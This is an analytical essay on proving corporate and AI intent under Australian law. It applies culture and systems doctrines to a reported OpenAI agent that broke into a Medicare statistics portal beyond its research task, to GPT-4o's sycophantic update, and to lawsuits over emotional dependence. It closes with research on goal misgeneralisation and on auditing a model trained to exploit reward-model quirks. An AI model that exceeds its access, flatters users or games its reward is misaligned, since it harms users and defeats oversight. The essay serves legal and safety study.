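| Route | What the prosecutor must prove | Can the company escape by proving due diligence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board of directors | The directors carried out the conduct with the required state of mind, or authorised or permitted the offence | No |
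| High managerial agent | Someone whose duties are important enough for their conduct to represent company policy did the same | Yes |
| A bad culture | The company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach | No |
| A missing culture | The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance | No |

The Code defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company generally or in the part of it where the activity took place. A careless culture in the chatbot team could therefore be enough, even if the chain's dispensaries were careful. The court can consider whether a high managerial agent had authorised similar offences before, and whether the person who committed the offence reasonably expected such an agent to approve.

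A company can use the due diligence defence only against the second route, by proving on the balance of probabilities that it took proper care to prevent the manager's conduct or permission. The defence is not available where the board was at fault or under the culture routes. The same evidence could still help the company under the culture routes, since a company that trained and supervised its staff well would find it easier to deny that it had a lawless culture.

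Due diligence also matters for strict liability offences, where the prosecutor need not prove a state of mind but an honest and reasonable mistake is a defence. Under section 12.5, a company can rely on such a mistake only if the employee who acted made it and the company proves due diligence. Poor supervision or a failure to get information to the people who need it can be evidence against the company.

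For negligence, section 12.4 lets a court combine the conduct of any number of employees and judge the company's conduct as a whole. Under this rule, the combined conduct of the three pharmacy teams that never shared information could make the chain negligent. Part 2.5 has no equivalent rule for combining employees' knowledge or intentions.

### Why prosecutors seldom use the culture provisions

Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, write that corporate culture has "languished" in Australia as a way of holding companies liable. One reason is that Parliament excluded Part 2.5 from much of the law on financial services, competition and consumer protection, where many large corporate cases arise. The attribution rules that apply there instead generally depend on the state of mind of an individual employee or agent.

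Even where the provisions apply, prosecutors have little guidance on what would prove a corporate culture. A court might want to see internal emails, staff surveys, bonus schemes or a history of similar breaches. Australian prosecutors must also act as model litigants, and Bant points out that this makes it harder for them to bring a case mainly to find out what the law means.

The other difficulty is inferring a particular state of mind from a culture. Suppose the pharmacy chain praises managers who launch on time and ignores those who ask for more tests. That shows impatience, but it does not obviously show that the chain intended customers to receive dangerous advice or knew that they would.

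The concept of corporate culture has been used much more successfully outside the courtroom. Australian inquiries have used it to judge whether casino operators were fit to hold a licence. Bant describes one inquiry that contrasted Crown Casino's "responsible gaming" policy with what it found to be a culture of profit at any cost. Such an inquiry can assess a company's general character without tying its findings to one offence. The Law Commission of England and Wales considered the Australian provisions for criminal trials and decided in 2022 not to recommend them.

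### Systems intentionality

Bant designed systems intentionality to connect a company's habits to the states of mind that the law requires. A company has no natural memory or thoughts, so it relies on systems to coordinate its staff and machines. Bant argues that companies think through these systems, so a court that correctly describes the system has found the company's state of mind, not just evidence of it.

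A system of conduct, in this theory, is an organised method for producing some conduct or outcome. A practice is a habit that staff follow by default and often teach to newcomers. A pattern is only repeated behaviour observed from outside. It does not show whether the behaviour was intended, but it may suggest that a system produced it. If a company's written policy differs from its actual practice, the practice counts. A court can identify the system from training materials, sales scripts, bonus rules, complaints procedures and employees' evidence.

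Running a system shows a general intention to engage in the conduct that the system organises. It shows that a company intended a particular result only if the system is of a kind to produce that result and always or usually does so. Bant's example is National Exchange, a firm that sent shareholders unsolicited offers to buy their shares for well below their value. The second page of the offer gave a correct range of values, yet 257 shareholders accepted. An Australian appeal court found that the firm had set out to exploit inexperienced people who would act against their own financial interests. The firm could make money only if some such people accepted, so Bant concludes that it intended to exploit them and knew they existed, even if it could not have identified any of them.

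Suppose the pharmacy chain tells its chatbot to settle every question, rewards managers for each phone call avoided and has nobody check the answers about medicines. The chain clearly intends to keep customers off the phone. But its savings do not depend on anybody taking too much paracetamol. It would save just as much money if every answer were right, so its system does not show an intention to hurt customers.

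A company also knows whatever it needs to know to run its system. If the pharmacy chain designed its chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines, it must know that customers ask them. Bant considers a company reckless when it intends to run the system, foresees a risk and unreasonably continues. That foresight can come from obvious risks in the system or from repeated harm that the company neither investigates nor corrects.

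This makes it harder for a company to dismiss its conduct as an error. Bant imagines a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but keeps producing pancakes. The first batch may be a mistake, but once the cook is selling the pancakes, the recipe is a pancake recipe. Between 2015 and 2019, companies in the Australian financial group AMP used automated systems to charge dead customers for life insurance and financial advice. The systems were set to keep deducting fees and had no working check for whether a fee was still due, so Bant argues that they worked as designed. To call the charges a system error, AMP would need evidence that somebody had failed to run the systems properly.

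AI systems fit this example only partly, because a trained model may behave in ways that nobody chose, whereas AMP's software applied a rule that somebody had chosen. People still run the system for releasing the model, supervising it and responding to complaints, and that system seems a safer guide to what the company intended than the model's behaviour.

### Productivity Partners v ACCC

When Bant and Faugno wrote, no court had endorsed systems intentionality. In August 2024 the High Court of Australia decided *Productivity Partners v ACCC*, a civil case that the consumer regulator had brought against a vocational college. The government lent students their fees and paid the college directly. Students still enrolled on a certain date owed the debt, even if they had never opened a lesson.

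The college used recruiters, and knew there was a risk that some would sign up people who were unsuitable or did not understand the debt they would take on. To guard against this, its staff phoned applicants to check their enrolments, and it withdrew inactive students before the debt arose. In September 2015, with enrolments falling, it dropped both safeguards. Enrolments rose sharply, and many of the new students never took part in their courses.

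Australian consumer law forbids unconscionable conduct, expressly including a "system of conduct". The High Court unanimously upheld the finding that the college had broken this law. The regulator did not have to show that the college wanted recruiters to deceive anyone. The college knew the risk and removed the protections to raise revenue, and the risk then became real. Some of the judges inferred the college's state of mind from its system, much as Bant proposes.

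The case was not a hard test of the theory, because senior people had known about the risk and identification might have produced the same result. The court also held Blake Wills, an executive who ran the college for part of the period, personally liable for being knowingly involved. His knowledge of the essential facts was enough, whether or not he regarded the conduct as unconscionable. The court was applying a civil statute that mentions systems, so a criminal court would not have to reason in the same way about an offence that does not mention them.

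The decision is useful for AI cases mainly because it treats the removal of a safeguard as evidence of a company's purpose. If the pharmacy chain switches off a filter for medicine questions, somebody has probably discussed what the filter was for. An investigator may struggle to find out what a company thought about a safeguard it never had.

### Inferring a company's mind from its conduct

Diamantis makes a simpler proposal, that jurors should treat a company much as they treat a human defendant. They would look at what it did, its other acts and the circumstances, then choose the state of mind that best explains them. The proposal draws on psychological research suggesting that people use the same mental processes to judge the minds of groups and individuals.

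Diamantis uses a British ferry disaster to show what is wrong with the existing rules. The ferry capsized after sailing with its bow doors open, killing nearly 200 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the company escaped conviction for manslaughter because no individual employee had been grossly negligent. Under Diamantis's proposal, jurors could judge the company's conduct as a whole.

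The same approach can help a company. In an American case, a lobbyist for a fruit growers' cooperative defrauded his employer to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. Judges upheld the charges against the cooperative, although they thought it looked more like a victim. Jurors looking for the best explanation of the payments might have blamed the lobbyist alone.

Bant considers the two theories close but distinct, because systems intentionality does not rely on inference. The difference would matter in court. Under Diamantis's theory, jurors could convict a company for a single act if the circumstances were damning enough, or acquit one whose conduct looked bad if there was an innocent explanation. Bant's theory requires a system, but once a court has found one, the company cannot defend itself by showing that its directors sincerely wanted something else.

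Diamantis's proposal also carries a risk, because people's judgments about intention depend partly on whether the outcome is harmful. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme while saying he does not care that it will harm the environment. Some 82 per cent said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and he was equally indifferent, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. Jurors who have just heard about a customer's liver damage might similarly see intention where they would otherwise see indifference.

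### Whether carelessness becomes intent

Critics can object that all these approaches treat carelessness as intent, and the Code is the most exposed to this objection. A company that fails to build a culture of compliance sounds negligent, yet the fourth route in section 12.3 allows a prosecutor to use that failure to prove intention. If an offence requires intention, the Code stops a prosecutor from relying on mere recklessness by the board or a high managerial agent. It sets no similar limit for culture, so on a literal reading a prosecutor could prove intention by showing only that the company's culture "led to" the offence.

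One reply is that the prosecutor still has to show, under the opening words of section 12.3, that the company authorised or permitted the offence. A court could read the culture routes that way and refuse to convict a company that was merely disorganised. This seems the better reading, since negligence has its own section.

Bant's theory leaves more room for mistakes. A step that staff forgot, or a program that someone installed wrongly, is a failure of the system and does not show what the company intended. Harm that continues while the company does nothing to stop it is better evidence of intent. The pharmacy chain may just have been careless if its chatbot gives one bad answer. But if customers complain every week for a year and the chain only sends each of them a voucher, it has adopted a practice of compensating customers while letting the dangerous advice continue.

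This answers the objection well where the company has seen the results, but less convincingly where nobody looked. Bant would let a court infer foresight from a system's obvious risks. However, under Australian criminal law, a motorist who absent-mindedly lights a cigarette at a petrol pump is not reckless, however obvious the danger, and a company should not be easier to convict than a person on the same proof. Still, companies rarely have the excuse of absent-mindedness. AMP charged dead customers for years, and many employees had time to consider what would happen when a customer with life insurance died. The longer a system runs, the stronger the inference that somebody noticed, so the inference is much weaker when an AI agent does something new.

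### The Medicare portal breach

That is roughly what happened on 19 June 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

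OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a government inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the incident unintentional. The company later apologised and announced an Australian task force.

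The most relevant offence is in section 478.1 of the Criminal Code. A prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI caused unauthorised access to restricted data, intended to cause it and knew that it was unauthorised. The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about similar incidents, warns that intention could be hard to prove when an AI model acts on its own.

#### Whether the agent's act counts as OpenAI's

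Section 12.2 applies to the acts of an "employee, agent or officer". An AI agent is probably not an "agent" in this sense, because a legal agent is ordinarily a person or company and the section refers to "his or her" authority. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* explains that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an English panel of legal experts, starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality, so liability must fall on a person or company. Australian courts do not have to follow the panel, but they would probably agree.

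Australian courts have already faced a similar question in patent law. In 2021 a judge held that an AI system could be an "inventor", partly because the word can describe a thing that invents as well as a person. An appeal court reversed the decision the next year. A prosecutor could still argue that companies should not escape section 12.2 by giving an employee's work to software. That is a good reason for Parliament to amend the section, but courts are generally reluctant to interpret the words of a criminal statute broadly against a defendant.

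The prosecutor could also rely on section 476.2, which does not depend on what the AI agent is. Under that section, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. Patrick (2026), in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?*, reports that OpenAI's own research team was using the agent. The employees who gave it a task and an internet connection were acting within their jobs, so section 12.2 attributes their conduct to OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that asking for research on medical spending does not contribute substantially to a break-in that nobody requested. The prosecutor's case would be stronger if those employees had also chosen to run the agent without the usual safeguards.

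#### Whether culture could supply the intention

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's board or a senior manager ordered or approved the intrusion, so the prosecution would have to rely on corporate culture and show what the part of OpenAI that ran these agents treated as normal in June. The missing safeguards are relevant, as is the fact that OpenAI discovered the breach only by searching old records. A message in which a researcher dismissed an earlier intrusion as unimportant would be much stronger evidence.

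OpenAI's slow and awkward notification is weaker evidence than it looks. It may reveal an attitude to reporting incidents, but the offence concerns access to data, which happened before the delay. Comparable incidents would help a prosecutor only if OpenAI knew of them before 19 June, which rules out the Hugging Face incident a month later.

Under the wording of section 12.3, a company's culture can establish its intention. If OpenAI's culture tolerated break-ins by its AI agents, a court could find that the company had permitted the offence, and would then have to treat it as having the required state of mind. But the section seems to assume that a human committed the offence. One factor it lists is whether the employee, agent or officer who did so expected a senior manager to approve. Here, as far as anyone has reported, no human intended any access. The court would have to find intention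 from culture alone, and would probably want strong evidence before doing so.

The prosecution would still fail under systems intentionality. OpenAI clearly intended to run research agents with fewer safeguards. It would have intended the intrusion too only if its system always or usually produced intrusions, but the known cases are a tiny fraction of the runs OpenAI reviewed. Recklessness is more plausible if people at OpenAI were aware of the risk, but section 478.1 requires intention.

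#### The official response

In September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*, 2026). By November he was less definite, giving no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because its conduct was technically legal (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Some Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution, but no charges have been reported.

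The government had meanwhile ordered a review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found the timing and method of OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate, but described the company's later cooperation as constructive. It also found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious attacks, were not suited to identifying an incident of this kind.

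The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator and will consider mandatory reporting of safety incidents. It will also consider a new offence for a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, no other country has legislated liability on those terms. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

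Burke's remark suggests that the government sees proof of a state of mind as the obstacle. An offence of failing to prevent harm would remove most of that obstacle, but Bant and Faugno point out that existing offences of this type tend to treat every guilty company as roughly negligent. A developer that ignored fifty warnings and one that overlooked a single setting could both be convicted of the same offence. Bant and Faugno would use each company's systems to tell the two apart, at least when a court sets the penalty.

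### Reading purpose from an AI system's behaviour

An AI system has habits too, and an investigator can study them in far more detail than a company's. A developer can put the same question to a model thousands of times and change one word, while nobody can rerun the college's enrolment season with one safeguard restored.

Suppose an investigator asks the pharmacy's chatbot about the paracetamol combination 1,000 times. In half the questions the customer hopes to take both medicines, and in the other half the customer would rather not take both. If the chatbot approves 300 times in the first half and 20 times in the second, it mostly tells customers what they want to hear. If it approves 160 times in each half, the customer's wishes make no difference, and the likelier problem is that it reasons badly about medicines. Both cases produce 320 dangerous answers, so the investigator couldn't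 tell them apart by counting those answers alone.

Bant's distinction between a pattern and a system is helpful here, because a stable pattern shows what the chatbot tends to do but may be an accident. Larry Wright addressed the same problem in biology in 1973. A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but he argued that only pumping is its function, because only pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, the chatbot may agree with customers and also overuse exclamation marks. If its developer's raters rewarded agreement, and the exclamation marks were only a side effect, then agreement is the better candidate for something the chatbot's behaviour is aimed at. To tell which was rewarded, the investigator has to examine how the developer produced the model as well as how the model behaves. A behaviour specification cannot settle the question because, like a company's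 formal policy, it may differ from actual practice.

It is harder to read a purpose from one incident. The Medicare agent tried one health body and then another, which suggests that it was pursuing the data rather than reaching the portal by chance. But this does not show whether OpenAI's agents generally bypass barriers. OpenAI's billions of recorded runs could help, though most are probably irrelevant because only those in which an agent met a barrier and had some way to bypass it are useful. If agents stopped at the barrier in nearly all of those runs, the breach was a rare failure. If they usually bypassed it, OpenAI's agents habitually bypassed barriers, even if this rarely caused trouble.

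The three corporate doctrines direct an investigator to different evidence about the same system.

| Doctrine | Where to look in an AI system | What it would show about the Medicare agent | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | The instructions or the coordinating agent in control | Its task was research, which does not explain the break-in | Overlooks tendencies that come from training |
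| Aggregation | Information held in different parts of the system | What it had found out, perhaps including that the data was restricted | Does not show what the information was for |
| Culture and systems | Behaviour over many runs, and the process that produced it | Whether agents like it usually go round barriers, and why | Needs many comparable runs |

Corporate culture and systems are the best model for attributing a purpose to an AI system, because they do not require an agent inside the machine directing it or assume that stored information guides behaviour. They also allow for mistaken attributions, which an investigator can detect by predicting what the system will do in a new situation and then checking.

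A company's staff can notice a bad practice and drop it, but a chatbot that agrees too readily cannot decide to retrain itself. That decision belongs to its developer or deployer. The chatbot's tendency to agree therefore reveals little about either company's state of mind until somebody there learns of it. If that company then keeps the chatbot running unchanged, the tendency becomes part of how the company chooses to serve its customers.

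## What training objectives can show

An AI system's behaviour shows what it tends to do. To find out why, a court can look at how the developer trained it. The training records may include the data, the scores that training rewarded, the weight of each score and staff messages arguing about them.

These records can be evidence of what the developer wanted, what it rewarded or what the model learned to pursue. The three are easy to confuse because people call all of them "objectives", but only the first is a state of mind. For example, the developer of the pharmacy chatbot's model may have wanted safe advice, rewarded answers that raters liked, and ended up with a model that agrees with customers.

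### How a model learns the wrong goal

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an AI agent that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies. During training, the agent always started at the left end of the level and the coin was always at the right end. When researchers later put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Running to the end had always led to the coin in training, so training had not taught the agent to tell the two goals apart.

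The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded it for doing so. A court that examined only the reward would find nothing wrong with it. The problem was in the training levels. When researchers trained an agent with coins in many different places, it learned to go after the coins. So the record of a training objective is incomplete without the data or situations the model trained on.

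In other cases the reward itself differs from what the developer wanted. If raters cannot check medical facts, they may give high marks to a confident wrong answer. A lawyer can ask the developer why it chose those raters and what it expected them to reward. In a case like CoinRun, the lawyer would have more to ask about testing than about the reward.

In both cases, inferring what a developer wanted from what a model learned is risky. Someone who inferred the CoinRun designers' intent from their agent's behavior would wrongly conclude that they wanted it to run to the right.

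### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's reward signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

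OpenAI deliberately chose the new signal, based on user ratings, which is good evidence that it wanted answers users would rate highly but poor evidence that it wanted flattery. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, so ratings are reasonable to learn from. OpenAI's own behaviour specification also discouraged sycophancy. On these facts alone, the choice of reward looks like a mistake.

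Weakening the primary signal would look worse if staff had understood before the update that it was restraining the flattery. It would then resemble the Australian college's decision in *Productivity Partners* to drop its checks on recruiters. OpenAI published its explanation a week after the launch and did not say when anyone had realized this.

#### The testers' doubts and the decision to launch

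Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked how a small number of users reacted to the new version. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had research under way on emotional reliance, but it had no pre-launch test for either.

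The earlier discussions show that people at OpenAI were aware of the general risk, and the testers warned, though vaguely, about this particular version. Recklessness would require someone to have connected the warning to the risk. A manager who had taken part in the discussions and then heard from the testers might well have done so, but one who heard only that the tone was off could have thought it was a matter of taste. A court would want to see what the testers wrote and who read it. Knowledge would require someone to have been practically certain of harm, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone was.

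OpenAI says it considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. It now calls this "the wrong call". Somebody made this decision on a particular date by weighing a warning against a benefit, so it is the right decision to examine for recklessness. But OpenAI has admitted only to bad judgement, not that anyone realised the update could endanger people.

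People often like being flattered, so users' approval could not show that the model wasn't flattering them. This was a serious flaw in the reasoning behind the launch. OpenAI's A/B tests also draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the company had just started to reward in training. Overlooking this is good evidence of negligence. If someone had pointed out the flaw before the launch, the managers' decision to go ahead would be evidence of recklessness.

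#### The rollback and OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. That OpenAI so quickly gave up a version its test users had liked is evidence that it had not wanted a flattering model, but only modest evidence, because a company may also withdraw something it wanted once customers complain.

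OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that trying to be supportive could have "unintended side effects". The statement did not mention the testers, whose doubts OpenAI disclosed in the longer account on 2 May. OpenAI had an interest in describing the episode as a mistake, so a court should not accept that description without seeing the internal records. The disclosure about the testers is more credible than the rest because it does not help the company.

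After that, OpenAI could no longer say it didn't know that rewarding a model for favorable user ratings might produce flattery. The same training choice made in June 2025 would be much stronger evidence of recklessness than it was in April.

### Whether rewarding engagement shows an intent to create dependence

Several people suing OpenAI argue that the flattery was deliberate. One of them is Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for more than a year. Carrier, whose representatives include the American litigation and advocacy group Tech Justice Law, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to maximise engagement and foster emotional dependency, and that it "performed exactly as OpenAI intended".

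Florida makes a similar claim in the suit it filed in June 2026. As Shanley reports in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, the state argues that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to increase engagement and subscription revenue.

We can't conclude that OpenAI intended people to become attached to ChatGPT just because it benefits when they do. The argument that it did rests on plausible premises. They are that OpenAI benefits when people use ChatGPT more, that people use it more when they are attached to it, and that OpenAI chose to build a chatbot that will make some users attached by flattering them, remembering their troubles and imitating empathy. But a company can want people to use its product and be indifferent to their becoming dependent on it, or even regret it.

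#### What the training evidence adds

Training records could help to close this gap, but what OpenAI has disclosed does not. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, not how long they stayed. Neither of OpenAI's statements describes a reward for time spent or for return visits. However, OpenAI looks at "usage patterns", among other things, in its A/B tests. If it tends to release whichever version people use most, its models could become steadily more engaging even without a training reward for time spent.

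Carrier relies mainly on the product's features and Alice's conversations. For example, the memory feature was on by default, and GPT-4o kept ending its messages with an invitation to go on talking. Those invitations might result from a reward for longer conversations, or from raters who thought a follow-up question was helpful or polite. The chat logs alone are not enough to tell which.

Carrier also cites Sam Altman's remark that the film *Her*, in which a man forms a deep emotional relationship with an AI, had "more than a little bit inspired" OpenAI. The remark is fairly good evidence that Altman wanted a humanlike assistant. It's weaker evidence that he wanted people to depend on it, although the film does show how people might come to depend on such an assistant.

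Her lawyers claim that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", citing the company's April 2025 statement that it "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But that statement weakens their claim, because admitting to an oversight is evidence of negligence rather than knowledge.

The lawyers illustrate how servile GPT-4o had become by the end of April with a reply it gave Alice on 21 April, three days before OpenAI began releasing the flattering update. If that reply was sycophantic, the problem was older than the update, and OpenAI's account of the added reward does not explain it. That helps Carrier by making the update look less like an isolated slip. But Alice died two months after OpenAI withdrew the update, so Carrier has to show that the versions her daughter used in June and July had the same fault.

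Her better argument is that OpenAI knew about the danger by May and kept offering a model that still posed it. She can also win without proving that anybody wanted users to become dependent, because her claims are for strict product liability, negligence, unfair competition and her daughter's death. Proof of intent would matter mainly for punitive damages.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied to similar allegations from eight states in October. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the company said teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users go to it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that it reminds people to take breaks.

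A low average makes it less likely that OpenAI built the whole product around compulsive use, but it is weak evidence about the people most at risk. If 95 per cent of teenage users spent 10 minutes a day and the other 5 per cent spent 100, the average would be only 14.5 minutes. The break reminders count against the claim that OpenAI wants people to stay as long as possible. They are also evidence that, by the time it introduced them, the company knew some people were staying too long.

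### The state lawsuits of October 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. The suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent assessments of the evidence.

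According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. This claim about OpenAI's purpose is based on how the chatbot behaves. Neither Xinhua nor Levy reports an allegation about a particular reward or training run.

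According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Florida claims that sycophancy was a designed feature of GPT-4o and cites OpenAI's April 2025 statement about it. But OpenAI said in that statement that it had failed to anticipate the flattery, so Florida will need other evidence that anybody designed it.

The headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes an accusation of "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct". Wilfulness and recklessness are different states of mind, and the evidence for each may differ. For the main charge, the most useful training record would be a measurement of flattery or emotional reliance that OpenAI made before it told parents ChatGPT was safe. It could show that the company knew its assurances were wrong, whether or not it wanted anyone to become dependent.

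California's suit over the Hugging Face attack concerns the conditions of training and testing, not the reward. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, despite being well aware that they can behave destructively and deceptively to complete a task. A developer may need to study a model without safeguards to find out what it can do, so the allegation fits recklessness better than an intent to attack anyone.

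### A formal test of intention

All these suits depend on the difference between aiming at a result and foreseeing it as a side effect. Ward and colleagues have proposed a definition of intention precise enough to test this difference in an AI system. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome from some other action would have made that other action just as good for the agent.

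In one of their examples, a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

In slightly simplified notation, suppose the agent follows a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing its actions. It intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

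E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. U is the agent's utility, or score, and E is its expected value. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that an agent does not count as intending something that would have happened whatever it did.

#### A numerical example

Ward and colleagues consider a system that recommends videos and scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Suppose it can show either an addictive clip, which the user will watch, or a drama, which the user will not. To adapt the example to the claims against OpenAI, suppose the clip also makes the user dependent on the app. One version of the system is scored only on today's viewing, while the other is also scored on tomorrow's, when a dependent user will come back and earn it another point.

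The clip scores 1 in the first version and 2 in the second. The table gives the drama's score when various outcomes are guaranteed.

| Guaranteed even if the system shows the drama | Drama's score, today only | Drama's score, today and tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The user watches today | 1 | 1 |
| The user becomes dependent | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

If the objective counts only today's viewing, the drama is as good as the clip once the user is guaranteed to watch. The system therefore intends the viewing, and the dependence is a side effect. If the objective also counts tomorrow's viewing, the drama is as good as the clip only when the user is guaranteed both to watch and to become dependent. The system then also intends the dependence, as a means of bringing the user back.

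The clip has the same effect on the user in both versions, and only the scoring differs. So a court should ask what a developer measured as success, and over what period. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That could mean asking people months later whether ChatGPT helped them, which should discourage flattery, or counting how many people come back, which could reward a model for making them dependent.

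#### Testing a system whose goals are unknown

The calculation assumes that the system pursues the score, but the CoinRun agent shows that a trained model may not. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an investigator guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its aim.

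Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. On a literal reading of the test, this odd result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have helped the model recognize what the text was about, or changed how it balanced helpfulness against avoiding harm. They also caution that the definition suits systems that adapt almost optimally to changes in their environment, and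 that it is unclear how far language models do.

An investigator could still use the method carefully. Comparing the pharmacy chatbot's answers to customers who hope for a yes with its answers to customers who don't would show whether it follows their wishes. Ward and colleagues' test adds a promise that the customer will be equally happy with any answer. If that promise cut approvals of the paracetamol combination from 30 per cent to 5, while an unrelated sentence of the same length left them at 30, that would be decent evidence that the chatbot had been trying to please people, though the promise might also have prompted it to take the question more seriously.

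#### Applying the test to a company

Investigators can also ask what the developer, OpenAI, would have done if it had been certain that people would keep using ChatGPT whether or not it flattered them. Internal experiments might answer this. If staff tested a less flattering version that people used just as much, and the company adopted it, the company probably did not want flattery for its own sake. If it rejected a less flattering version because fewer people came back, it wanted the return visits. And if the people who rejected that version believed that emotional dependence brought users back, they were using dependence as a means, which is very close to what the states allege.

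OpenAI could still be at fault even if it did not aim to make users dependent. The man with the garage did not intend to destroy the car, but he knew that he would, so under the *Model Penal Code* he acted knowingly. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a change in training made one in 100,000 of them seriously dependent, it would affect 5,000 people. A manager who had seen and believed that figure would have foreseen the result, even if they would have preferred to avoid it.

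### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

A court would probably need experts to examine the model itself to establish what it learned. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether experts could do this. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that rate answers during training.

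In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about some fifty supposed quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of the quirks but left a few out. The finished model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not merely a list of habits.

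Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used tools that pick out meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

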